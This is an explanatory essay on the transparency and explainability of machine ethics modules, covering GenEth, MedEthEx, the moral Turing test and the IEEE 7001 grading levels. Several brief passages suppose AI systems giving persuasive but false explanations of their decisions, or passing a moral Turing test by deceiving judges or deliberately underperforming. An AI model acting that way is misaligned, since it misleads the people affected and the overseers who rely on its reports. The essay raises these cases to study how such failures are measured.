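# Transparency and explainability of machine ethical decisions, and why they are hard to measure

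## What it means for a machine's moral decision to be transparent

Machine ethics draws on computer science and moral philosophy to try to build machines whose behaviour is governed by moral considerations. Examples include controllers for unmanned aircraft that pick the least bad breach of the Rules of the Air and small robots that abandon their own task to keep a person out of danger. Such machines often have a separate part, the ethics module, which determines which of the available actions are morally permissible or best. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, credit the first working example to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepted any command that involved lethal force, assembled the evidence about the situation in logical form, and vetoed the command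 if it breached any of a list of prohibitions and obligations.

Many writers on machine ethics and some regulators want machines' decisions to be transparent. A system is transparent to a person if that person can get honest and relevant information about why it acted as it did. The demand for transparency is stronger for moral decisions than for others. Drivers put up with a satellite navigation system that picks a strange route without giving a reason, as Dennis and Fisher point out, but people are less likely to put up with a system that has violated their privacy without explanation.

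The field usually states its aim in the philosopher James Moor's terms. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor starts with machines that merely have ethical effects, such as a watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount, have ethical considerations built into their design. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation, decide what should happen, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the main example, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor recommends aiming for explicit agents because they are sophisticated enough to matter but not so sophisticated that they might never exist.

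Dennis and Fisher read Moor's classification as requiring an explicit agent to be able to justify its choices. Two surveys of the field, *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) and *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), list this ability under full agents instead. Moor's wording in 2009 allows either reading, but his proposal for testing explicit agents fits Dennis and Fisher's better. He writes that one could compare a robot's verdicts with human verdicts or ask the robot for its justifications, and he prefers justifications because humans so often disagree about verdicts. In his view, a robot whose justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers would have shown its competence in that area of decisions. The weakness of this test is that a justification can be persuasive without being a true account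 of how the robot reached its decision.

### One missed dose

Suppose a care robot lives with an 80-year-old woman who takes a blood-pressure tablet every morning. One day she refuses it. The robot could alert a nurse but does not. That evening, her daughter finds the tablet on the table and wants to know why nobody was told.

If the robot keeps a log of the considerations its ethics module weighed, and the daughter may read it, the decision is transparent to her in a limited sense. She may still not understand it, because the log consists of variable names and numbers. Explainability is transparency in a form that a given audience, especially one of non-experts, can understand. The engineering association IEEE makes a similar distinction in its transparency standard, IEEE 7001. Explainability therefore depends on the reader as well as the machine. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*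 (2021) defines it as reasoning applied to transparent insights, which the audience interprets using its background knowledge and in a particular context. A nurse who knows what a single missed tablet of this drug does to a patient might find an explanation in the log, but the daughter would need someone to supply that knowledge.

An explanation describes what led the system to its decision. In this case, it might be that the module rated the risk from one missed tablet as low and the woman's wish for privacy as strong, so it gave priority to her wish. A justification gives reasons why the decision was morally right, whether or not those reasons produced it. Here, the justification is that a competent adult may refuse a tablet and that one refusal does her little harm. People confuse the two because they can sound alike, as they do here. But if the robot had stayed silent because its wireless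 link had dropped, the same justification would still hold, although it would not explain the silence. If a programmer had set the weight on privacy far too high by mistake, a report of that mistake would fully explain the decision without justifying it.

Explanations also vary in faithfulness, plausibility and comprehensibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what actually produced the decision, plausibility is how convincing its reader finds it, and comprehensibility is how well a given audience can follow and use it. The robot with the dead link might still display a sentence about respecting the mother's choices. The daughter would probably find it convincing and easy to follow, but it would be false. A printout of the true fault codes would be faithful but useless to her. A questionnaire can measure whether the sentence persuaded her, and a quiz can measure whether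 she understood it, but neither can reveal the dead link, because she doesn't know about it.

Moor's test has this problem. A robot that always produced the sentence about respect would do well on persuasive justification, whatever had gone on inside it. The test therefore rewards plausibility and would not work as a measure of transparency. Moor did not offer it as one, since he wanted evidence of moral competence, and he grants that a robot's design and physical workings also supply important evidence.

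How hard it is to obtain a faithful explanation depends on how the machine works. Arkin's governor can report the prohibition that triggered its veto. A design from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, which Dennis and Fisher also describe, simulates each possible action and scores how close each human comes to danger, how close the robot comes to danger, and how close it gets to its goal. It then picks the action with the highest weighted total. The faithful explanation of that choice is a weighted sum, which an engineer can read, but a layperson can't tell from it why one score counts more than another. Dennis and Fisher argue that optimising several objectives at once reduces scrutability, their word for the ability to understand how a system reached a decision. They prefer explicit logical rules, though they admit that a derivation from such rules can also be hard to follow.

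Many current systems, such as language models, provide neither rules nor a short list of weights. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before its answer. If the care robot ran on a language model, it might write a fluent paragraph weighing privacy against harm before deciding to stay silent, but that fluency would not be evidence that the paragraph had shaped the decision. One way to check is a counterfactual test, in which a researcher changes one feature of the case to see whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. For example, the researcher could replace the tablet with an insulin injection, which is far riskier to miss. If the robot had explained its silence by the low risk of missing the tablet, that explanation implies that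 it should now call the nurse.

### Explainable to whom, and about what

Software engineers have tried to turn the demand for explanations into something a customer can put in a contract. They class explainability as a non-functional requirement, meaning one that covers how well a system does something, such as how safely or clearly, rather than what it does. In 2019, Köhl and colleagues complained that it was often unclear what people meant when they demanded explainability, and gave the requirement a standard form. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) quotes this form, in which the writer of the requirement must name five things: the system S, the group G that should receive explanations, the context C in which the group receives them, the explanandum X (the thing that needs explaining), and the aspect Y of X that the explanation should cover.

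In the missed-dose example, S is the robot, X is its decision not to alert the nurse, and C is the conversation at home that evening. In the table, these three stay fixed and the other two vary.

| Group G | Aspect Y | What the robot's explanation has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The daughter | How the robot rated the risk | A plain statement that one missed tablet of this drug does little harm, and the medical advice behind it |
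| A maintenance engineer | How the robot rated the risk | The risk value in the log, the threshold for an alert and the data from which both came |
| The daughter | Whose wishes counted | The mother's instruction that the robot should not report refusals |

An explanation that satisfies the first row fails the second, because an engineer cannot use a reassuring sentence to find a faulty threshold. The third row requires a different kind of information, and disclosing it could be a problem because the mother may have wanted her instruction kept from her daughter. *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) draws from the literature 57 qualities of a system that explainability might improve or harm, so more explanation is not always better.

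Calling a robot explainable is incomplete without saying what can be explained and to whom. According to *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), information explains X to a group G only if taking it in makes any representative member of G understand X, and there is probably no single explanation of a system as a whole. The German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, in *Explainable AI. Explain for whom. What. And why* (2025), also wants explanations fitted to their audience, with different ones for developers and consumers.

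Chazette and colleagues object that the account of Köhl and colleagues doesn't specify what the explanation should cover. Their review of 229 papers found very different answers, including the system in general, its reasoning processes, the relation between its inputs and outputs, the internals of its model, and its intention. They propose instead that a system is explainable with respect to one of its aspects, for an addressee in a context, if and only if some explainer can give the addressee information that enables her to understand that aspect. One advantage of this definition is that the explainer need not be the machine, so a nurse who reads the log aloud and interprets it would count.

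The objection seems only half right. The 2019 form does have a place for the thing that needs explaining, and the replacement also leaves that thing unspecified. Timo Speith is an author of both papers, so the later one is closer to a revision than a dispute. It adds a list of the things that people have wanted explained and warns engineers that they have to choose.

For 18 months, Sporsem and colleagues followed developers and hospital clinicians in Norway who faced that choice while working on a system that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team first tried to show the patterns the model had learned, but the results did not satisfy the clinicians. A simple graph of the predictions did, because they could check it against their own assessment. The trial covered nine infants and three clinicians, and the system made medical forecasts rather than moral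 decisions, so it is weak evidence of how often users in general feel this way. It does show that a sensible team can begin with the wrong Y and find the right one only by building prototypes and watching people use them, and that users can be content while the inner workings stay obscure. That may be acceptable for a doctor with years of training, who can compare the machine's judgement with her own, but the daughter has less to compare it with.

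Both definitions depend on the word "understand", which *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) says is still not clearly defined. The article distinguishes comprehension (knowing that something is so) from enabledness (knowing how to do or decide something), and each can be shallow or deep. The daughter may comprehend that the robot rated the risk as low without knowing how to make it report the next refusal. The same explanation could therefore pass a test of comprehension and fail a test of enabledness.

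### What a measurement needs

To measure anything, one needs a defined quantity, a reference to compare it with, and a procedure on which different raters agree. A thermostat is easy to assess because the quantity is temperature, the reference is the threshold on the dial, and any two people with a thermometer will agree on whether the heating came on when it should. When researchers cannot measure a quality directly, they measure a proxy, something that stands in for it. The daughter's satisfaction with an explanation might serve as a proxy for its transparency. How good a proxy it is depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. If the false sentence about respect earns the same satisfaction score as a true account, the score has poor construct validity as a measure of transparency, however carefully someone collected it.

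Two recent papers try to define the quantity more precisely. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) splits the general requirement into three parts. The explaining system must be able to produce an explanation, the information in it must contribute to the understanding of any representative of the target group, and a good explanation must be correct and measurably help that person. Testing correctness requires comparing the explanation with what went on in the robot, while testing help requires observing the daughter. A single score for "goodness" would therefore not show which of the two had failed.

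*An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (2025) goes further and writes the requirement in a formal logic. An effect, such as the nurse receiving no alert, is explainable for a particular agent if the system satisfies a stated property about what that agent knows of the effect's cause. In logics of this kind, an agent knows something when it is true in every course of events consistent with what she has observed. If the robot's silence is consistent with both a deliberate decision and a dead wireless link, the daughter does not know the cause and the system fails the requirement. The requirement can also cover chance, so a robot that settled close cases by a coin flip might have to report the result of the flip.

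This property is precisely defined, and an engineer can check it against a model of the system without asking for anyone's opinion. But its use of "knows" assumes that the daughter draws every logical consequence of what she sees, which a real person doesn't do. The property captures whether the information reaches her, which is transparency, but not whether she can make sense of it.

Getting raters to agree is a separate difficulty. Chazette and colleagues describe non-functional requirements as subjective and relative, and therefore hard to validate. They reached good agreement on an easier task, choosing which papers to include in their review, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, two philosophers and a computer scientist had the harder task of sorting published machines by the type of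 ethical theory they embodied. After several rounds of discussion, they still could not agree on four papers. Raters who must judge how good a machine's moral reasons are can expect more trouble agreeing, since these assessors only had to decide which theory a machine followed.

Among the obstacles, Tolmeijer and colleagues discuss the lack of a reference answer at greatest length. They argue that there are facts about whether a photograph shows a giraffe, whereas the existence of objective moral values is controversial, and even people who believe in such values admit that it is difficult to know what those values permit. Testing a moral machine still requires some correct answer, and they consider three possible sources for one.

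Lay people's moral opinions differ between cultures and within countries, as they do in the United States over abortion and euthanasia. Widely shared opinions can also be wrong, as when people in much of the world broadly agreed that slavery was acceptable. Experts in ethics disagree on fundamental questions, and some researchers doubt that their training makes them better moral judges. The law doesn't cover most of everyday morality. Lying is legal in most contexts, for example, yet people would be outraged by a machine that constantly deceived them. Tolmeijer and colleagues still give law and professional codes a limited role in areas with detailed rules, such as armed conflict and engineering.

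A formal proof can establish that a machine obeys its specification, but someone still has to show that the specification is morally right. Dennis and Fisher report such a proof for an ethics module on an unmanned aircraft. An automatic checker verified that the module would choose a plan that violated some principle only if every other available plan was worse according to a ranking the designers had supplied.

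Tolmeijer and colleagues present the lack of an ultimate moral standard as a severe problem, but then suggest it may matter little in practice if designers keep moral machines to mundane settings. Runaway trolleys are exceedingly rare, and in many domains laypeople and experts largely agree on what counts as decent behaviour. This is a reasonable reply where verdicts are concerned, since most people would presumably agree that the robot should call the nurse over a missed dose of insulin, and one could build a test from such cases. But people most want an explanation when they disagree with a decision or don't know what to think of it, and a test made up of uncontested cases is little help in assessing those explanations. The daughter would hardly have asked for reasons if the answer had been obvious to her.

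The argument also applies only to the moral correctness of what a machine does, which makes justifications hard to grade. Faithfulness depends on what actually happened inside the machine, and people can establish that without agreeing on morals. Two people who disagree completely about a patient's right to refuse medicine can still agree that a wireless link was down and that the robot's stated reason was false. Checking this requires access to the machine's workings, which is easy with an explicit rule and much harder with a language model.

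The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues found 49 papers, published between 1994 and 2018, that described 48 machines. Nearly 35% of the machines explained their output. Over half of the authors reported no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios or the remark that the results looked reasonable. The rest were split about equally between tests and formal proofs. The field had no benchmarks and no consensus on what the correct output was. Most of the machines used classical techniques such as logic and rules, from which explanations are comparatively easy to extract, so the low share that explained their output probably reflects their builders' priorities more than technical limits. The 35% is also only a proxy for transparency, because it counts every machine that produced an explanation, whether or not the explanation was faithful or anyone understood it.

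In their 2025 survey, Zhong and colleagues still take the explicit ethical agent as the goal. They arrange the field by the source of a machine's ethics, the way it reaches a decision, and the way researchers evaluate it. Data sets have become a prominent source. As examples, they cite nine works that draw on surveys of the general public and three that draw on experts. Lay opinion has thus become a common source of machines' ethics, although Tolmeijer and colleagues had found it inadequate as a standard for testing them.

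Zhong and colleagues build their survey around five open questions, one of which is how to measure whether a machine keeps to the expected level of ethics. Their overview divides evaluation criteria into computational efficiency and two kinds of ethical performance, normative and descriptive. Elsewhere, they use "normative" for how one should act and "descriptive" for how people actually judge, so the field has two standards for evaluating machines, although it wanted one. The overview has no separate heading for the quality of a machine's explanations.

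## GenEth: a moral rule learned from ethicists that people can read

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have built several ethics modules whose moral rules people can print out and read. A program learns each rule from ethicists' verdicts on individual cases. The printed rule is the one that produces the module's verdicts, so it is easy to get faithful explanations from these systems, while it is hard to get them from a language model. However, the person who receives an explanation may still be unable to follow it.

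The Andersons' first attempt was Jeremy, a program that followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely that was. The program multiplied each pleasure estimate by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on its likelihood, and recommended the action with the highest total. Anderson, Anderson and Armen explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) that they moved on because most ethicists think such a sum can approve violations of individual rights, such as killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

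They turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several duties at once, including keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it binds unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross's only advice on which duty is stronger was to use intuition, and Anderson and colleagues feared that this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. Their solution was to collect cases on which ethicists agree, have a computer find a rule that reproduces the verdicts, and revise the rule as further cases come in. This back-and-forth between cases and principles comes from John Rawls, who called it reflective equilibrium.

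### A patient refuses treatment

The medical adviser they built, MedEthEx, handles a single dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The choice involves three duties: to prevent harm, to improve the patient's quality of life, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a value for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. For harm, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −1 means it will probably cause some harm that the worker could have prevented. For autonomy, trying again always gets −1. Accepting the patient's decision gets +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if not. For a decision to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand the situation and be free enough from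 outside pressure and from internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases and took the right answers from the medical ethics literature and their own ethicist. The table gives the values in the order harm, benefit, autonomy. The difference is the value for the right action minus the value for the wrong one, so a positive number means the duty favours the right action.

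| Case | Try again | Accept | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses a life-saving antibiotic on long-standing religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| 2. Refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| 3. Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, wrongly convinced that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
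| 4. Refuses safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

From these cases MedEthEx learned a rule with four clauses. One action is preferable to the other if the differences in its favour meet any one of them:

1. autonomy is at least 3;
2. harm is at least −1, benefit at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
3. harm is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2;
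4. benefit is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

In a case that was not in the training set, a patient refuses the life-saving antibiotic of case 1 because of a false rumour rather than his religion. His decision is not fully autonomous, so trying again has the values +2, +2, −1, and accepting the refusal has −2, −2, +1. The differences in favour of trying again are 4, 4 and −2. They fail clauses 1 and 2 on autonomy but meet clause 3, since 4 is more than 1 and −2 is just enough. Accepting the refusal, with differences of −4, −4 and 2, meets no clause. The worker should therefore try again.

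In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe how such a system can explain its choice. It identifies the clause that decided the choice, traces that clause to the cases it was learned from, and cites those cases as support. In plain words, the explanation here might be: "Try again, because accepting his refusal would do him avoidable harm and the refusal isn't fully autonomous. The ethicists gave the same answer about a man who refused chemotherapy in the false belief that he had no cancer." The first sentence faithfully explains the choice if the duty values are taken as given. The second justifies the choice by analogy, and that justification is only as good as the ethicists' judgement of the earlier case.

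The differences also meet clause 4, so the system could equally have cited the large gain in quality of life and the patient with the growth. Both explanations would be true, but a relative might find one much easier to accept.

The dilemma allows 18 combinations of values. The rule recommends accepting the refusal in 11 of them and trying again in the other seven, and it never recommends both. Anderson and colleagues put the whole rule in one sentence: challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of the duty to prevent harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. A nurse could remember that sentence, but it is the researchers' own paraphrase of the rule's four clauses.

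A weighted sum like the Bristol robot's total score could not reproduce the ethicists' verdicts. Suppose the duties had fixed positive weights *h* for harm, *b* for benefit and *a* for autonomy. Case 1 would require 3*a* to be greater than 4(*h* + *b*), while case 3 would require *h* + *b* to be greater than *a*. Then 3*a* would have to be greater than 4*a*, which is impossible. The sum fails because a fully autonomous refusal takes priority however much harm or benefit is at stake, while a less autonomous one can be outweighed by fairly small amounts.

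### Learning the clauses

Both systems find their clauses by inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. GenEth, the 2014 successor, extends the approach to any field an ethicist chooses. It starts with no list of duties and builds one from the cases.

Anderson and Anderson demonstrate it on assisted driving, where the dilemma is whether the car should take control from the driver. In their opening case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist decides that the car should not take over, and names three relevant features: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The differences are 0, 0 and 2. GenEth also creates the mirror image, 0, 0 and −2, which stands for the wrong verdict. It then proceeds as follows:

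1. It sets the lower bound for every duty to the minimum, −2, so that the rule covers the right verdict and the wrong one alike.
2. It raises the bounds until the rule no longer covers the wrong verdict. Here it is enough to raise the bound for autonomy to −1.
3. If raising the bounds has also excluded a right verdict, it adds a new clause to cover that one, and repeats the process.

In the next case, a driver keeps weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist wants the car to take over. The differences are 0, 2 and −2, so the existing clause rejects this answer because of the loss of autonomy. GenEth therefore takes the last step and adds a clause under which an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane.

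If an ethicist enters two cases with identical values but opposite verdicts, GenEth treats this as a contradiction. If both verdicts are correct, the ethicist must have overlooked a feature that distinguishes the cases or used too coarse a scale, and has to add the feature or refine the scale. This may be the most useful kind of transparency the system offers, because the experts have to say what their disagreement or change of mind depends on. However, it benefits the ethicists who train the system rather than the people its decisions affect.

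### The test against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth's rules with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. It had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, responding to a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered the questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the system's. On every question, most of the five gave the same answer as the system.

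These figures should be discounted somewhat. One of the five ethicists was the project's own and agreed with the system every time. Excluding that person, the result is 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions also came from the training cases. GenEth adjusts its rule until it reproduces every training verdict, so the other ethicists' answers to those questions showed only whether they shared the opinions used to train it. Only the remaining 40% tested whether the rule extends to new cases. Each dilemma had two possible actions, so random guesses would have matched the system's choices about half the time. The agreement on verdicts is still respectable, but the test was very small.

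Agreement on verdicts does not measure whether people can follow the reasoning. A neural network that gave the same 28 answers without reasons would also have scored 123 out of 140. To test comprehensibility, the Andersons could have shown nurses or drivers the clauses and a new case, asked them to predict what the system would do, and counted how often they were right.

The Andersons believed they could raise the score by rewording the questions to emphasize the ethical features. The ethicists read a description in words and had to judge for themselves how much harm or benefit was at stake, whereas the system worked from numbers. Some of the 17 disagreements may therefore have been about the numbers rather than the rule, and the test could not separate the two.

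Disagreement was highest on refusal of treatment, the subject of MedEthEx. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to leave such a sensitive topic to a machine. They also hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. That is a sensible limit on what to build, but it excludes the contested cases, where explanations matter most.

### Why a readable rule can be hard to follow

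GenEth's driving rule grew from one clause after the first case to two after the second, three after the fourth and five after the sixth. Three of the five clauses have a single condition each. Under these, an action is preferable if it does better by at least 1 on staying in lane, on preventing a collision, or on preventing imminent harm to people. Of the other two, one has two conditions and the other has four.

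Each clause is short enough to read aloud, but it is hard to see how the clauses work together. Suppose a driver is drifting towards a cardboard box and the car can avoid it only by steering into an empty lane. Taking over is better for preventing a collision, which satisfies one clause, while leaving the driver in control is better for staying in lane, which satisfies another. Each action then counts as preferable to the other, so the rule ranks them as equal, although most people would surely want the car to steer round the box. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a rule learned from so few cases doesn't cover everything a driving system would have to do. Adding another case would presumably fix this problem, but it would probably also add conditions to the rule.

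Some of the numbers in the clauses have no moral meaning. Clause 2 of the medical rule requires the difference in autonomy to be at least −1. In this dilemma that difference is always ±2 or ±3, so any bound from −1 to 2 would give the same verdicts. The bound is −1 only because the search stopped there. Anderson and colleagues also say that other sets of clauses would fit the same cases, and that their program favours clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. The reason a patient hears therefore depends partly on a programmer's preference for short clauses.

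The Andersons chose inductive logic programming partly for its explanatory power. In the 2014 paper they argue that a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, would produce a less clear rule from the same driving cases. They may be right, but they report no test of this with readers.

A more serious difficulty is that the explanation takes the duty values as given. Suppose the 80-year-old woman from the earlier example refuses her blood-pressure tablet because she wrongly thinks she has already taken it, and her nurse consults MedEthEx. The refusal is not fully autonomous, and the tablet would do her a little good. If the nurse judges that one missed dose is unlikely to cause harm, both actions get 0 for harm, so the case matches case 2 and the advice is to accept the refusal. If she judges that some harm is likely, trying again gets +1 and accepting gets −1, so the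 case matches case 3 and the advice is to try again. The advice depends on the nurse's choice between 0 and 1, and no clause explains that choice.

The interface Anderson and colleagues describe gives users some help with this. Users answer questions about the case, and the interface turns their answers into duty values using knowledge from ethicists. A determined reader could trace a value back to an answer. But each value combines how intense the harm or benefit is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects, and the rule receives only the combined number. GenEth also leaves probability and timing to other components, which must work out the current values before the rule applies.

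In one of the driving cases, a driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, and the ethicist wants the car to leave the driver in control. The case description notes that the GPS destination is a hospital. An explanation citing "prevention of imminent harm" would be faithful to the rule. But if the car had inferred the emergency from the GPS alone, it would give the same explanation for a surgeon speeding because she was late for work.

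Dennis and Fisher describe a later use of GenEth in which a system continually evaluates actions using a principle with eight ethical features. The features include honouring commitments, maintaining readiness, respecting autonomy and preventing immobility. To explain a choice, the system reports how two options compared on the features and refers to the principle. This is manageable with three duties, but with eight features the listener would have to consider eight comparisons for every option the robot rejected. If differences could run from −4 to 4, as they do in MedEthEx, there would also be about 43 million possible combinations instead of 729.

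### The moral Turing test

Anderson and Anderson credit Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser with inspiring their test. The three proposed a moral Turing test in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered restricting the conversation to morality. The machine would pass if judges could not identify it more often than chance. The idea is appealing because the judges need not settle which moral theory is true, so the test seems to avoid the need for an agreed moral standard.

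Because this version rewards skill at talking about morality, they also considered one based on conduct. The judge reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine did, with all identifying details removed. If the judge had to pick out the machine, one that consistently behaved better than people would be easy to identify. The judge is instead asked which of the two acted less morally, and the machine passes if judges do not choose it significantly more often than the human. GenEth's test is simpler than either version because nobody has to tell machine from human or rank their conduct.

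Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that imitation is the wrong basis for evaluating an autonomous system, even when the test uses scenarios of action. They object that a machine could pass by deceiving the judges or despite inadequate reasoning. It could also pass while performing below its ability, as might a rescue robot that can search a building faster than any person but only matches a human's record. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, agree with them that morality is mainly about action and that the test measures conversation. This is a fair criticism of the version of the test based on conversation, but less so of the one based on conduct.

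Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead of the test. Designers would build the system to represent explicitly the norms behind its decisions, so that people could check that its reasoning reliably leads to the right behaviour. MedEthEx comes close to this. Anyone can use its four clauses to work out by hand what it will advise in all 18 cases before it is used with patients, which would not be possible with a machine that merely talked well about autonomy.

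Some writers still see a use for the test. *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test* (Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, 2015) considers whether it could guide the design of moral machines even though it assesses only behaviour. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) and followed with a reply, *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports a modified version run with a language model.

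The best reply to Arnold and Scheutz is probably that verification isn't enough by itself. As with the formal proof for the unmanned aircraft, somebody still has to judge whether the norms are good, and only people who look at what the norms recommend can do that. The Andersons' rule, for example, was open to inspection from the start, but they still needed ethicists to tell them whether its verdicts were acceptable. Behavioural tests are also the only kind available for a machine whose reasoning nobody can read.

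This reply is a successful defence of testing behaviour, but the moral Turing test still doesn't measure transparency, because it has the same weakness as Moor's test. Verification does better on faithfulness, but it doesn't measure comprehensibility either. An engineer could verify a rule with 50 clauses that no patient would manage to read.

### Learned rules since GenEth

The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) groups MedEthEx and GenEth with EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medication. All three learn which of two actions takes precedence in a dilemma. Other researchers have since applied the method to customer service, where companies' codes of ethics consist of abstract principles, such as honesty and confidentiality, whose meaning varies with the context.

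*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) describes software that evaluates conversations with customers against such a code. When no rule fits a case, a learning module uses inductive logic programming to produce one. The rules remain explicit, but the set can grow while the system is in use, so anyone investigating a complaint would need to know which rules were in force at the time of the conversation. A model trained on one of the data sets of moral judgements that Zhong and colleagues describe may match people's verdicts as well as GenEth did, but it has no explicit rules for people to read.

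## IEEE 7001: a standard that grades transparency from 0 to 5

People can inspect a machine's moral choices if it follows a printed rule like the Andersons', but many machines have no such rule. The transparency standard IEEE 7001 covers those machines too, because it grades the information people can get from a system and leaves the system's design to its makers. Assessors give a grade from 0 to 5 by checking for features such as a manual, a data log or a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?" They can agree on whether a care robot has a data log without sharing any moral views, so the standard is probably the best case so far for treating transparency as measurable.

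*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the thinking behind the draft standard. It cites a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, more than any other principle. The guidelines define transparency vaguely and in different ways, so the draft defines it as the transfer of information to a stakeholder, either from the system or from its designers. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and presented "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". Explainability is again the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

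This definition is demanding because it covers both faithfulness and comprehensibility. The care robot's false sentence about respecting the mother's choices would fail on honesty, and a printout of fault codes would fail on form if it were given to the daughter. The grades depend on a set of much shorter requirements.

### Five audiences

A system gets a separate grade for each of five groups. The non-expert groups are end users and the general public, which includes bystanders. The expert groups are safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

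Each group wants information for its own purpose. Users want a simple way to find out what the robot does and why, so that they can predict its behavior. Bystanders should know that they are dealing with a machine and what it records about them. Certifiers look for evidence that the makers built the system to its specification and that the specification was the right one. Investigators try to reconstruct the events before an accident. Lawyers have to interpret the investigators' findings and may also want to know how the company manages quality.

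Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, divided the audience for transparency into three groups and suggested that finer distinctions might be needed. In their account, designers must be able to open up the system, find the remaining faults and improve it. Regulators need confidence in the system before they allow it into society, and insurers need to know who is liable when it goes wrong. Users need an accurate idea of what the system can do, because advertising can exaggerate its abilities and a robot's manner can make it seem benevolent or experienced.

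Charisi and colleagues add that users mainly want a system that is safe and follows their own ethical norms, within the law. If the daughter asked whose wishes had counted, she would be asking about those norms. The user levels of IEEE 7001 don't cover her question, since they concern how a system behaves and don't mention norms.

### What each level requires

The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system would already have or could easily add. It made the higher levels harder in order to push designers beyond current practice.

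The wording for users changed before the standard was published. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes the later wording from an August 2021 draft and reports that the published standard has no significant changes that affect the study. The table compares this wording with the slightly earlier version from Winfield and colleagues, and includes the investigators' levels from that version.

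| Level | Users, earlier draft | Users, August 2021 draft | Accident investigators, earlier draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Barely any, or none | None |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident and can play them back |
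| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the most recent activity | A log in a recognised format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the activity in a given situation | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
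| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The later draft fills the gap at level 5 and replaces "honest" with "truthful" in its definition of transparency. Its wording is also looser. A maker could satisfy the requirement for "interactive training material" with a quiz, whereas a simulation would have to imitate the robot. Some of the difference may arise because Winfield and colleagues shortened the levels and adapted them to robots.

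Level 3 is an old idea. In 1972, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could answer questions about why it had done something. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues still considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics, though methods were emerging.

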